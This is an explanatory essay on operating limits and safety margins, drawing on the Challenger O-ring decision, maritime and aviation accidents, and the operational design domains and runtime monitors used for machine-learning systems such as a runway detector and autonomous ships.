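| 1 in 25 | 38% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% |

The safe flights are weak evidence for whether the managers or the engineers are right, since they are only 1.27 times as likely if the managers are right as if the engineers are. They could easily have happened even if the true risk was 1 in 25. The calculation also assumes that every flight took place in the same conditions, but safe launches in warm weather are much weaker evidence about a launch in the cold.

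### Challenger: the evening before the launch

NASA planned to launch the shuttle Challenger at 9:38 on 28 January 1986. The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. When a booster ignited, the pressure opened the joints slightly, and the rings had to move quickly to keep hot gas from escaping. Cold makes rubber stiffer and slower to move.

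The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight, in January 1985, had been at 53°F (12°C). On that flight, hot gas got past the first ring in two joints and blackened the grease behind it.

According to testimony published by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, held a conference call with NASA managers on the evening of 27 January. The engineers recommended against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F because they had no flight experience below that temperature.

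Both sides had some evidence. NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, cited two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F (−1°C), though not in a real joint. Hot gas had also got past O-rings on a flight at 75°F (24°C), which seemed to show that cold was not the cause. In a 1985 laboratory test, Thiokol had checked whether an O-ring would stay in contact with metal plates as they moved apart. The ring stayed in contact at 100°F, lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and at 50°F had not regained contact after ten minutes.

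When NASA asked Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch but would not go against it. Thiokol's managers then left the call to talk privately. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. About half an hour later, the company recommended launching.

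Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening he and his colleagues found themselves trying to prove that the motor would not work, and they could not. Boisjoly described the same reversal.

When the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is outside the tested conditions, a launch goes ahead if the engineers have to show that it is unsafe, but not if they have to show that it is safe. During the hearings, Feynman pointed out that Boisjoly could not have proved that the joints would fail, because five of the six held on the day.

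Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. He said he had objected to introducing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one, and that such a limit might have delayed the launch until April. Questioning a limit based largely on one flight was reasonable. But Thiokol had suggested in an earlier call that day waiting until noon or the afternoon, so a delay of a few hours was also an option.

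Challenger took off at 11:38 in an air temperature of 36°F (2°C), according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. A joint in the right booster failed, and the shuttle broke up after 73 seconds, killing all seven people on board.

### Temperature limits that did not cover the joint

During the break in the conference call, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, argued that the booster was qualified only for temperatures from 40 to 90°F. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald found this absurd because there was so much propellant that even several hours at 100 degrees below zero would cool it by only a few degrees, while the rings near the surface would become much colder.

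A reading within the propellant limit therefore showed very little about the joints. The Bourbon Dolphin had the same kind of mismatch, because its program compared the vessel with limits for supply ships.

On the morning of the launch, a team inspecting the launch pad for ice measured about 25°F on the left booster and about 8°F (−13°C) near the bottom of the right one. The team did not report these readings because NASA had no launch limit for surface temperature. The launch director, Gene Thomas, later testified that he had not known about Thiokol's concerns. He said he would not have launched if the launch criteria had included a minimum temperature of 53°F.

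### What the earlier flights showed about cold

The day before the launch, the managers compared only the flights with O-ring damage, which were spread between 53 and 75°F with no obvious pattern. A pattern emerged when the Presidential Commission later included the undamaged flights.

| O-ring temperature | Flights | Flights with damage to these joints |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F (17°C) or below | 4 | 4 |
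| 66°F (19°C) or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four coldest flights would be among the seven with damage would have been only about 1 in 300. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data. But the pattern was clear enough to justify a closer look before launching in colder weather.

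A committee that reviewed shuttle safety for the US National Research Council did a fuller analysis after the accident. In the Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, the chance p that hot gas would erode the first ring in a joint depends on the temperature t in degrees Fahrenheit:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 8.3 − 0.17t

| O-ring temperature | Chance of erosion in each joint | Expected number of eroded joints out of six |
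|---|---|---|
| 75°F | 1% | 0.1 |
| 65°F | 6% | 0.4 |
| 53°F | 33% | 2.0 |
| 31°F | 95% | 5.7 |

The last row is for 31°F, the joint temperature predicted for Challenger, which is 22 degrees below the coldest flight in the data. The committee's 90% interval runs from 50% to 100%. Even this interval assumes that the formula still holds at a temperature no flight had tested.

After eroding a joint's first ring, gas still had to get past it, erode the second ring and get past that too before it could destroy a shuttle. From earlier flights, the committee could estimate the chances of gas getting past the first ring and of it then eroding the second, at about 29% each. It had no data for the last step, because no second ring had ever failed. If an eroded second ring had a 1 in 4 chance of failing, the chance of losing at least one of the six joints would be about 11%, with a 90% interval of 1%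 to 12%. If it was certain to fail, the chance would be about 39%.

In the best-known analysis, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley (1989) estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F. Waiting for a warmer day would therefore have removed most of the risk. The University of Waterloo uses their article to teach students the danger of judging a trend from part of the data.

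An estimated 13% chance that the joints would fail would not have met the demand to prove the launch unsafe, but it would have been more than enough to stop the launch under a rule that engineers must show it is safe. The statisticians had the advantage of knowing which joints and which variable to study, but they used only data from before the launch. The committee also found the effect of temperature statistically significant, though its size was uncertain.

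NASA was not used to calculating probabilities of failure. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) describes the agency's resistance to doing so and quotes its former head of reliability as saying that statistics "don't count for anything".

### Whether the managers broke the rules

According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, the commission concluded that the managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, and that they failed to inform senior officials or act promptly.

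Vaughan started with much the same view. In Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she recalls that about halfway through a year of reading the testimony, she realised she had made "a tremendous mistake". The actions she had taken for violations were consistent with NASA's rules. She told Columbia Magazine that the commission had not understood the managers' language and so had not understood how they made decisions.

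In July 1985, after gas had eroded a secondary O-ring for the first time, Mulloy placed a launch constraint on the shuttle, which he then waived for six flights in a row. He testified that a launch constraint meant presenting the problem at the review before each flight and checking whether the latest damage was within previous experience. An outsider might take the term to mean a ban on flying.

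Under this procedure, each flight that returned with damage could widen the range of damage that counted as normal. NASA's model had predicted that a ring could erode by at most 0.090 inches (2.3 mm), and a laboratory test had shown that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing. On the flight that led to the constraint, a first ring had eroded by 0.171 inches. The engineers blamed this on an inadequate leak test of that joint and increased the test pressure, and the flights continued.

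Vaughan's account explains this better than the idea that managers simply ignored the rules. It does not clear them completely, because NASA required launch constraints to be reported to the next level of management, and the commission found that this one never was. Still, following every rule would not have been enough if the rules allowed staff to redefine what was acceptable after each flight.

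### The hindsight objection

All these accounts come from people who knew the outcome, and hindsight makes a warning look much clearer than it was. Hardy testified that the conference call was similar to discussions before many earlier flights, and nobody has counted how many of those warnings were not followed by an accident.

Rasmussen raises the related objection that written rules cannot cover every situation, so people adapt them all the time. Nuclear plant operators do so even in tightly controlled work, often for good reasons. Civil servants can go on strike just by following every rule. After an accident, investigators can therefore nearly always find someone who broke a rule, but this does not show that breaking it caused the accident.

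Accident reports also leave out the cases that ended well, so researchers who study only accidents cannot tell how often the same behaviour is harmless. NASA's managers made a similar mistake when they looked only at the flights with damage.

Feynman also examined the shuttle's main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, and found that NASA had loosened its standards there too. Originally, NASA approved a running time only after two sample engines had each run twice that long without failure. It later set the limit for one set of turbine blades at 1,375 seconds, although engineers had already found cracks at that running time. NASA then argued that a cracked blade did not count as a failure unless it broke. Feynman accepted that this might be safe, but the evidence was thin.

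This example comes from the same agency, so it doesn't show that drift is common elsewhere. Records of everyday work are better evidence of how common it is. Airlines record pilots' approaches to the runway on nearly all their flights. If an aircraft's speed, rate of descent or path is outside set limits close to the ground, the approach is unstable, and pilots must normally climb away and try again. In a 2017 report for the Flight Safety Foundation, Tzvetomir Blajev and William Curtis found that pilots did this in only about 3% of unstable approaches.

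Pilots can check this limit, because they can read their speed and rate of descent. The figure suggests that making a limit visible is not enough to stop people who expect to get away with crossing it. The port inspections in Rotterdam give some evidence about less visible limits, since more than a third of the ships checked had not followed their securing manuals.

These figures support the claim that people often cross limits without an accident. They do not show that organisations gradually get worse, because that would require comparable measurements over several years. The evidence for such drift comes mainly from detailed histories of a few organisations.

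### An uncrewed vessel kept out too long

Drift can also begin with people who are not at the scene. The *CHIRP Report*, from CHIRP Maritime's confidential reporting programme for seafarers, describes an uncrewed survey vessel that capsized on its way back to port. Managers had extended the mission beyond the vessel's planned limits for commercial reasons, even though the marine team had warned that the weather was getting worse.

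The marine team understood that the vessel was outside its limits, but the commercial team did not. CHIRP Maritime also asks whether the managers accepted more risk because nobody was on board. The vessel capsized in a busy waterway, where it could have endangered others while adrift.

The report is anonymous and gives no wind speeds or limits, so outsiders cannot judge how far the managers exceeded the limits. It fits Rasmussen's account of commercial pressure better than it fits the other two theories, because it describes a single decision rather than a gradual change in standards.

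### Treating "not assessed" as "no"

The most direct remedy is a rule against operating in conditions that no one has assessed. Thiokol's engineers in effect asked for this when they advised NASA to stay within its flight experience. The best evidence that it would have worked is Thomas's testimony that a 53°F minimum would have stopped him. He said this after the accident, but he had no obvious reason to ignore a limit in a document he used for most launch decisions.

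The rule needs a careful definition of "assessed". The 53°F minimum was only the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown, and two joints had suffered damage on that flight. The commission thought damage was almost certain below 65°F. If people count every condition they have survived as assessed, the rule will allow more each time they survive a worse one.

The rule also needs a way to extend the limit. Otherwise the organisation can never do anything new, and managers will look for ways round the rule. The engineers could have tested full joints at low temperatures in the months before the launch. Boisjoly said he had been trying to get more data on the rings since October.

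Software and forms can support the rule by offering "not assessed" as a result alongside "pass" and "fail". Without it, a missing check is easy to overlook. The ice team's readings went unreported because there was no limit to compare them with. If the team's form had listed the booster's surface temperature as "not assessed" and required someone to resolve that entry before launch, the readings might have reached an engineer who understood them.

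No trial has compared tools that give two results with tools that give three, so the evidence for this remedy comes from accidents like these. After the Midway overrun, Southwest made a similar change to its program, which no longer showed a stopping margin for tailwinds above the limit.

A problem can also be labeled closed before it is solved. In December 1985, NASA asked Thiokol to close O-ring problems that had been open for a long time. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, listed 17 reasons for closing them, although his team was still looking for a solution. When the commission asked why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." NASA's tracking system showed the problem as closed five days before the launch. Mulloy said this was an error, but it meant that the last review did not list the problem as open.

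The National Research Council's committee also objected to words such as "unlikely" in NASA's risk assessments, because two engineers could use the same word for very different probabilities. It wanted a number, a range of uncertainty and written reasons. For the O-rings at 31°F, a range from 50% to 100% would have shown how little anyone knew.

### Earlier checks and authority to stop

A check is useful only if there is still time to change the plan. YM Efficiency's chief mate had about 45 minutes before loading started. Thiokol's main call with NASA began less than 13 hours before the planned launch, and the engineers were still making charts as they sent them. With a few more weeks, they might have found the pattern in the earlier flights or tested a cold joint.

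Someone also needs the authority to stop. CHIRP Maritime recommends that operational teams be able to act on safety without interference from managers. This would probably have helped the survey vessel's team, who knew about the danger but could not bring the vessel home.

People with the formal authority to stop an operation do not always use it. Hardy had said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, so the company effectively had a veto. According to the commission, Thiokol gave this up to accommodate a major customer. Pilots on an unstable approach also have full authority to climb away, but they rarely do.

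How a manager asks for objections can matter too. At the end of the call, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed with the new recommendation, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly still opposed the launch, but said nobody had asked for his view on the final decision. Asking each engineer by name, before the managers announced their position, would have made it harder to mistake silence for agreement.

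### Independent review and training

NASA already had several levels of review before each launch, but each level got its information from the one below. After the cold flight in January 1985, Thiokol prepared an 18-page briefing that warned about low temperatures. By the time it reached the highest level, it had shrunk to a single page that described the risk as acceptable and did not mention temperature. A reviewer who had only that page could not have found the problem.

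An independent reviewer needs access to the original data and a career that does not depend on meeting the schedule. After the Challenger accident, the Presidential Commission recommended a safety office that reported directly to the head of NASA. The loss of Columbia 17 years later suggests that the changes were not enough or did not last. Vaughan, who also worked on the Columbia investigation, recalls a woman crying at a NASA lunch because the agency had repeated its mistake.

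Training can help if it covers what a tool leaves out. A container ship's officer needs to know that a stack weight check does not account for the order of the containers, and a launch manager needs to know that propellant temperature is a poor guide to the condition of the joints. Rasmussen also recommends letting people learn to handle work close to the boundary. He thinks that operating near a known boundary may be safer than requiring a very large margin, which people will gradually reduce under pressure.

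People can drift from procedures after training, so someone has to check how they work. MarineLink's *Pilot Vessel Grounding Linked to Ineffective Use of Electronics* (2026) describes a pilot boat that hit rocks in New Zealand in December 2024. In patches of fog, the master was steering by familiar landmarks instead of making proper use of the compass and electronic charts. Investigators found that techniques that work most of the time can become normal, and that the port had no formal way to check everyday navigation. The port now assesses its masters every six months, which is a sensible response but too recent to show whether it prevents accidents.

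According to a Flight Safety Foundation article on aircraft maintenance, workers may depart from procedures because the right one does not exist or is not available. More training will not fix the problem in those cases.

### When a rigid limit is dangerous

A strict limit can be harmful in an emergency, as the crew of the Spirit of Discovery found when they could not override the automatic protection of the ship's propulsion pods in a storm. A captain may also have to exceed an engine limit, and risk damaging the engine, to avoid a collision that could sink the ship.

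Under US aviation rules, the pilot in command may break the operating rules as far as necessary to deal with an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action.

Experienced people tend to overestimate how often their judgement is better than a procedure. Bohn (2013), in *Not flying by the book*, a draft history of flying procedures, argues that standard procedures, when properly introduced, were clearly better than leaving pilots to rely on their own skill. Many pilots resisted them, partly to keep their independence, and Bohn thinks many people died in the Second World War because the change was slow. This historical comparison cannot fully separate the effect of procedures from the effects of better aircraft and training, but all large military and civilian aviation organisations now use standard procedures, which is evidence in their favour.

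How strict a limit should be depends largely on whether waiting is safe. Challenger was on the ground, and the survey vessel's managers could have called it back before the weather got worse. Stopping would mainly have lost time and money, so there was little reason to allow exceptions. A ship in a storm or an aircraft short of fuel may have no safe way to wait, so its crew needs to be able to override a limit. Preferably, the override is recorded so that someone on land notices if emergencies are becoming routine.

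## How the tested conditions of an AI system are stated and monitored

An AI system that steers a ship or finds a runway in a camera image usually keeps producing answers even when its surroundings are nothing like those its engineers tested, whereas a captain can recognise an emergency and override a limit. Engineers therefore write down the conditions in which the system should work, called its operational design domain (ODD). Many also add a runtime monitor, which checks whether those conditions still hold while the system is in use. The monitor is a verification tool and, like a ship's loading computer, can be unable to check some limits.

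### From driving to aviation

The operational design domain (ODD) began in automated driving. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) quotes a definition that covers restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, as well as road or traffic features that must be present or absent. A car's ODD might be motorways in dry weather and daylight, with no pedestrians.

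EASA's version applies to a single AI component instead of a whole vehicle. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, point out that engineers use the term both for the conditions they would like to cover and for those they can specify. Engineers can rarely specify the conditions completely, which is often why they chose machine learning.

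A domain also needs to include the relations between its parameters, not just their ranges. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two. For example, a car may be able to drive at 120 km/h and to turn in a 6 m radius, but not at the same time. Experts can usually write down the ranges, but the relations are much harder to specify, especially when they involve the weather.

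### The IMO's code for autonomous ships

The IMO adopted the idea for shipping in May 2026 in its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). The code covers cargo ships on which software or people ashore perform some of the crew's functions, even if a crew on board performs the others.

The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory, and its provisions use "should" throughout. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, to enter into force on 1 January 2032 (*New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) describes this as the earliest date and notes that the timeline may need to change. The legal scholar Neves da Luz explains in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* that, until then, the code's effect depends largely on how flag states use it when they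 approve ships.

Under the code, each ship has an operational envelope, a description of what the whole ship can and cannot do. It includes the ODDs of the individual systems, the area of operation, the environmental limits and the division of work between people and software. The code then distinguishes several states:

| State | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | The ship is within its envelope | Continue |
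| Degraded state | A system has a fault or is outside its ODD, but the ship is still within its envelope | Continue as planned for this state |
| Fallback state | The ship cannot stay within its envelope and enters a state that its designers defined in advance | Avoid harm until the ship is back within its envelope |
| Unsafe state | The ship is outside its envelope and has not reached a fallback state | Raise an alert and activate a contingency plan |

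Suppose fog makes a ship's camera-based lookout unreliable. If radar and a remote operator can keep a proper lookout, the ship is in a degraded state and can continue. Otherwise, it has to enter a fallback state.

The code does not prescribe particular fallback states, but it requires that the ship be able to anchor by itself or by remote control during one. The Bayesian was at anchor when it capsized, so even a fallback state such as anchoring has limits. Under the code, designers should assess the risks of a fallback state and be able to test how the ship enters and leaves it.

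The definitions apply "fallback state" only to a ship that cannot stay within its envelope, but the chapter on system design also applies it to a system that continues at reduced performance, which is closer to a degraded state. A designer who follows the chapter's usage could count a ship as having a fallback when it can only continue at reduced performance.

The code's most important provision for unchecked limits is that an autonomous system "should be able to detect whether its current state of operation meets the ODD". The ship should also raise an alert when a critical system has left its operational design domain (ODD) or is about to. The code does not specify how reliable this detection must be.

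The code is more specific about stability. Each ship should have a system that continuously assesses stability and hull strength, measures the ship's motions and suggests a new course or speed if the motions exceed set thresholds. Such a system would have supplied measurements that were missing on YM Efficiency and the Spirit of Discovery. The code does not include lashing forces among the things the system should assess. For cargo, designers need only consider whether stowing, securing and monitoring need special arrangements. An autonomous container ship still has to follow its cargo securing manual under SOLAS, but its stability system could meet every item in the code without calculating the forces that broke YM Efficiency's stacks.

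### Why "clear daylight" may not match the data

The code's template for describing an envelope suggests limits on wind, sea state, visibility, water depth and day or night, which mariners understand and inspectors can check. But an AI system that learned from examples will not necessarily perform equally well throughout "daylight". For example, its training images may include very few with low sun on the water.

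Dario and colleagues worked with a program that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They described its domain in four conditions:

- The runway has distinctive markings.
- The aircraft is within a cone-shaped approach path to exactly one runway.
- The whole runway is visible in the image.
- It is clear daylight, with no fog, rain or other bad weather.

Six quantities define the cone, including distance from the runway (0.08 to 3 nautical miles) and roll (no more than 10° either way). Dario and colleagues compared a public set of 12,212 synthetic training images for this task with the cone and found that only 64% were inside it. They discarded the rest and trained the program on 6,410 images of just 22 runways, although the stated domain includes every runway in the world with distinctive markings.

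They then tested the program on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. Their results imply that it made errors on about 20% of the images inside the cone and 22% of those outside. The boundary was therefore a poor guide to where the program would fail, partly because the program sometimes worked outside the cone. That is no reason to rely on it there, but the similar error rates also show that staying inside gave little protection.

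Stating a range for each parameter can also hide gaps in the data. If the training images cover 80% of the range of each of six parameters, and the parameters vary independently, the images cover only 0.8⁶, or 26%, of the combinations. An engineer who checks the parameters one at a time will find good coverage of each and miss the gaps in the combinations.

### Deriving the domain from data

Christensen and colleagues suggest working in the other direction and calculating the domain from recorded operating conditions. Their method has five steps:

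1. Collect recorded states, such as combinations of altitude, speed and distance, and remove duplicates.
2. Place a bell-shaped function on each recorded state. It equals 1 at that state and falls towards 0 further away. The functions are wider where the recorded states are close together and narrower where they are isolated.
3. Combine the functions into a score for any new state.
4. If some states are known to be outside the domain, shrink the nearby functions until those states get a low score.
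5. Use recorded states held back from the earlier steps to choose the lowest acceptable score, so that the method will wrongly exclude no more than a chosen share of similar states, for example 10%.

The combined score for a state x is

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

where each αᵢ is the contribution of one recorded state. Two neighbours that contribute 0.6 each give a score of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. In one of the paper's tests the lowest acceptable score was 0.9923, so a new state would need six such neighbours to count as inside.

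Christensen and colleagues tested their method on preliminary versions of a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, using 622,110 recorded states for its vertical part and 385,925 for its horizontal part. They could compare the method's results with the domain experts had already defined. More than 99% of the states the method accepted were inside the experts' domain. But it accepted only 59% of the test states inside that domain for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part.

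Even the loosest threshold accepted only 63% for the vertical part, so most of the shortfall there came from the data. The recorded states left large parts of the experts' domain empty. Real coverage is probably lower, since half of the test states were deliberately chosen to be close to recorded ones.

The method is clearly better than drawing a single outline around all the data. When the researchers removed a region from the vertical data, the smallest outline without dents still included 55% of the test states in that region. Their method wrongly accepted 4% of those states, and about 0.6% after they marked the region as outside.

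However, the resulting domain shows where data are plentiful, which may not be where operation is safe. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that it includes unsafe conditions that were recorded and leaves out safe ones that were not. A 53°F launch limit for the space shuttle would have had the same weakness.

### How a runtime monitor works

A monitor for the runway program would work like this:

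1. **Inputs.** The monitor receives the camera image. It also receives the aircraft's position and attitude from other sensors, such as satellite navigation.
2. **Comparison.** It compares the position and attitude with the stated ranges, or properties of the image with their distribution in the training images.
3. **Threshold.** It decides whether the difference is large enough to matter. A range has a fixed edge, but for a distribution someone has to choose a cut-off, such as the most extreme 1% of training images.
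4. **Alarm.** If the input is past the threshold, the monitor rejects the image or warns the crew.
5. **Fallback.** The aircraft continues without the program's answer, for example by using another navigation aid or handing over to the pilot.

If a monitor checks four independent properties and each check rejects 1% of normal images, the monitor will reject about 4% of normal images in total. A looser threshold reduces these false alarms but lets more unusual images through.

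The fallback has to work in the time available. At 140 knots, an aircraft covers 3 nautical miles in about 77 seconds, and a pilot who takes over near the end of the approach has only a few seconds left. On an autonomous ship, the fallback may be a master in a control centre ashore. Neves da Luz warns of a capability gap, in which the master is responsible for the ship but lacks the information, time or means to intervene. He suggests that trials of the code include attempts to override the system under time pressure, because a count of voyages without accidents would not reveal this gap.

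### Three kinds of monitor compared

Dario and colleagues built three monitors for the runway program and measured them in the same way:

- Stated conditions: this monitor checked whether the aircraft was inside the approach cone.
- Unfamiliar inputs: this one compared each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges with the training images. They based it on a method that Torens and colleagues published in 2025.
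- Model behaviour: this one examined values from the last layer of the program before its output. It rejected an image if they fell outside the ranges recorded when the program had been right.

The researchers counted an answer as wrong if the program missed the runway, reported one that was not there, or placed it too inaccurately. By this strict standard, the program was wrong on about 20% of the ordinary test images. The percentages below are calculated from their results.

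| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors among rejected images | Errors among accepted images | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 20% | 0% |
| Stated conditions | 21% | 22% | 20% | 23% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 19% | 21% | 20% | 20% |
| Model behaviour | 11% | 38% | 18% | 20% |
| All three | 41% | 24% | 18% | 48% |

Rejecting 41% of the images at random would have caught about 41% of the errors, compared with the 48% actually caught. On these images, the monitors of stated conditions and unfamiliar inputs were hardly better than chance at finding errors. Only the monitor of model behaviour was clearly better, since the program was wrong on 38% of the images this monitor rejected.

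The researchers regard the monitors as complementary because combining them caught more errors than any one alone. The table is weak evidence for this, since combining monitors that reject inputs at random would also catch more errors. Their second experiment supports the claim better. They added blur, noise, fog or excess brightness to the images but left the position data unchanged, so the monitor that checks the stated conditions could not detect the change.

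| Images | Program wrong | Unfamiliar inputs: errors caught | Unfamiliar inputs: images rejected | Model behaviour: errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% |
| Light fog | 24% | 37% | 40% | 21% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 95% | 27% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 19% | 16% |

When the images were very noisy, the monitor of unfamiliar inputs rejected all of them, which is reasonable given that the program was wrong four times out of five. The monitor of model behaviour detected only 6% of the errors. It checks the program's internal values, and the noise apparently changed those values but left them within the recorded ranges.

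Frosted blur is more worrying because it nearly doubled the program's error rate, yet the monitor of unfamiliar inputs rejected no more images than before. The monitor measured only four properties, and the blur seems to have left them mostly within their normal ranges. A monitor can detect an unfamiliar image only if the image differs in a property the monitor measures.

The stated domain excluded fog, but the monitor of stated conditions could not check for it because the image data contained no weather information. The monitor of unfamiliar inputs partly made up for this missing check in heavy fog, but much less in light fog.

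Dario and colleagues conclude that their monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use. They tested simple methods on one task with synthetic images, so more sophisticated monitors may well perform better, and the ranking of methods could change. Still, the experiment shows that a monitor's performance on one kind of unfamiliar input does not reliably predict its performance on another.

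### Why most alarms can be false

Most of an accurate monitor's alarms can be false if the system rarely leaves its domain. Suppose people use a system 10,000 times, including 100 times outside its domain. A monitor that catches 95% of those 100 uses and raises a false alarm in 5% of the others would produce 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

| | Outside the domain | Inside the domain | Total |
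|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| No alarm | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms are right, or 16%. In general, if p is the share of uses outside the domain, s the share of those that the monitor catches and f its false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

About 2% of the alarms would be right if only 10 of the 10,000 uses were outside the domain, compared with 68% if 1,000 were. So if half the images used to test a monitor are unfamiliar, its alarms will look far more trustworthy than they will be in ordinary use.

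The monitor is still useful, because it reduces the share of uses without an alarm that are outside the domain from 1 in 100 to 5 in 9,410, or about 1 in 1,900. The 495 false alarms may be acceptable if the fallback is only to ask a person to check an answer, but not if a ship has to stop in a busy channel each time.

People also get used to alarms that are usually false. On the Ever Smart, the chief officer's program marked the excessive forces, but he still found no problem with the plan. Under the IMO's code, designers should keep the number of alerts low and, where practicable, give no more than one for each situation.

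Reducing false alarms would raise the share of alarms that are correct more than catching the last few cases would. If the false alarm rate fell from 5% to 0.5%, about two thirds of alarms would be correct. If the share of cases caught rose from 95% to 100% instead, only about 17% would be.

False alarms are a bigger problem with a camera because every image can cause one. At ten images a second, a 5% false alarm rate means one false alarm every two seconds on average. Designers can require several alarms in a row before the system reacts, but this delays its response to real alarms. It also prevents fewer false reactions than designers might expect, because consecutive images are so similar that one false alarm is often followed by another.

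### What 3,000 tests without a failure show

A monitor can at best keep a system within conditions like those in its tests. How safe it is there depends on the tests.

Suppose a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

If a system passes all 3,000 of its tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%, which is 3 divided by the number of tests. Despite its perfect record, the system could still fail about 10 times in 10,000 uses. To show a rate below one in a million, engineers would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

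The bound applies only if the tests resemble real use, including in how often each condition occurs. Wiesbrock illustrates this with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs would measure an accuracy of 94%, while one with the proportions reversed would measure 86%. With the actual ratio in Germany, about three dogs to every four cats, the accuracy is 90.7%, so neither result applies there, even though both testers did their work correctly.

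The same thing can happen with a rare operating condition. The table shows what 3,000 tests without a failure imply about a system's failure rate at night, depending on how many of them took place at night.

| Tests at night | 95% upper bound on the failure rate at night |
|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 0 | none |

If only 30 of the tests were at night and the operator then uses the system at night half the time, nearly 5% of all uses could fail without contradicting the test results. The overall bound of 0.1% would still be correct for the mix of conditions tested.

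Wiesbrock proposes describing the domain together with the probability of each condition, and drawing test cases in those proportions. Engineers would keep dividing the conditions into finer classes until the system is about equally likely to fail anywhere within a class. He admits that engineers can rarely do this fully, but argues that a rough model of how often conditions occur is better than none.

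The tests also have to be independent. Dario and colleagues kept all images of a runway together when they divided their data, because pictures of the same runway are too similar. If 3,000 test images came from only 30 runways, and the program either always or never worked on a given runway, the engineers would in effect have done 30 tests. The upper bound would be 9.5% of runways instead of 0.1%.

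A change to the software can make the old tests irrelevant. Under the IMO's code, operators should re-evaluate the ship's concept of operations, the document that describes its envelope, after changes to hardware, software, operation or management. If the concept changes, they must also repeat the affected part of the risk assessment.

### Which gaps monitors close

A monitor of stated conditions is most useful where a check might otherwise be missed, as long as someone has set a limit and a sensor measures the quantity. It applies the limit every time and does not depend on a busy officer remembering to run a calculation.

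A monitor can prevent some checks of the wrong condition by comparing inputs with their valid ranges, as Columbia's engineers could have done with the size of the foam. But the monitor needs correct inputs, and if the stated domain is larger than the region the data cover, it can accept inputs from outside that region.

For an unassessed condition, a monitor can report that the situation is unfamiliar, which is more useful than an unjustified pass, but it cannot determine the missing limit. It may also report nothing, because an unassessed condition can still be familiar. A monitor trained on the Bayesian's own records would have classified lying at anchor with the centreboard raised as normal. It might have reacted to the rising wind, but by then the crew had only minutes.

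Most quantities that the available tools cannot measure still cannot be measured after a monitor is added. A monitor may shorten a delay by calculating faster than a person, but it cannot replace a sensor, and its score needs a tested threshold, as the acoustic warnings on Titan did. A score for how unfamiliar an image is does not give the probability of an error. Engineers have to test the system on unfamiliar images and count the failures to find out how the two are related.

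### Stating a domain for general-purpose AI

A runway detector has one task, so its engineers can at least list the conditions that affect it. Developers of general-purpose models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, usually don't have such a list.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed extending the operational design domain (ODD) to general AI models. She argues that without a defined ODD, these models have too many possible uses for their safety to be evaluated. Developers would instead assess a model separately for each intended use, just as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design for particular requirements and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle.

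Her domain has five categories:

- the application, such as law, finance or human health
- the people involved, including users, those whose data the system processes and anyone who checks its output
- the parts and interfaces through which harm could arise
- characteristics such as age, disability or language, because errors may affect some groups more than others
- the organisation's assets, such as data and money

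This gives developers a systematic way to look for risks. Khlaaf also distinguishes between a system being safe and a system doing what its designers intended, since a system can meet its specification and still harm people. Using a system within its stated domain therefore does not guarantee safety.

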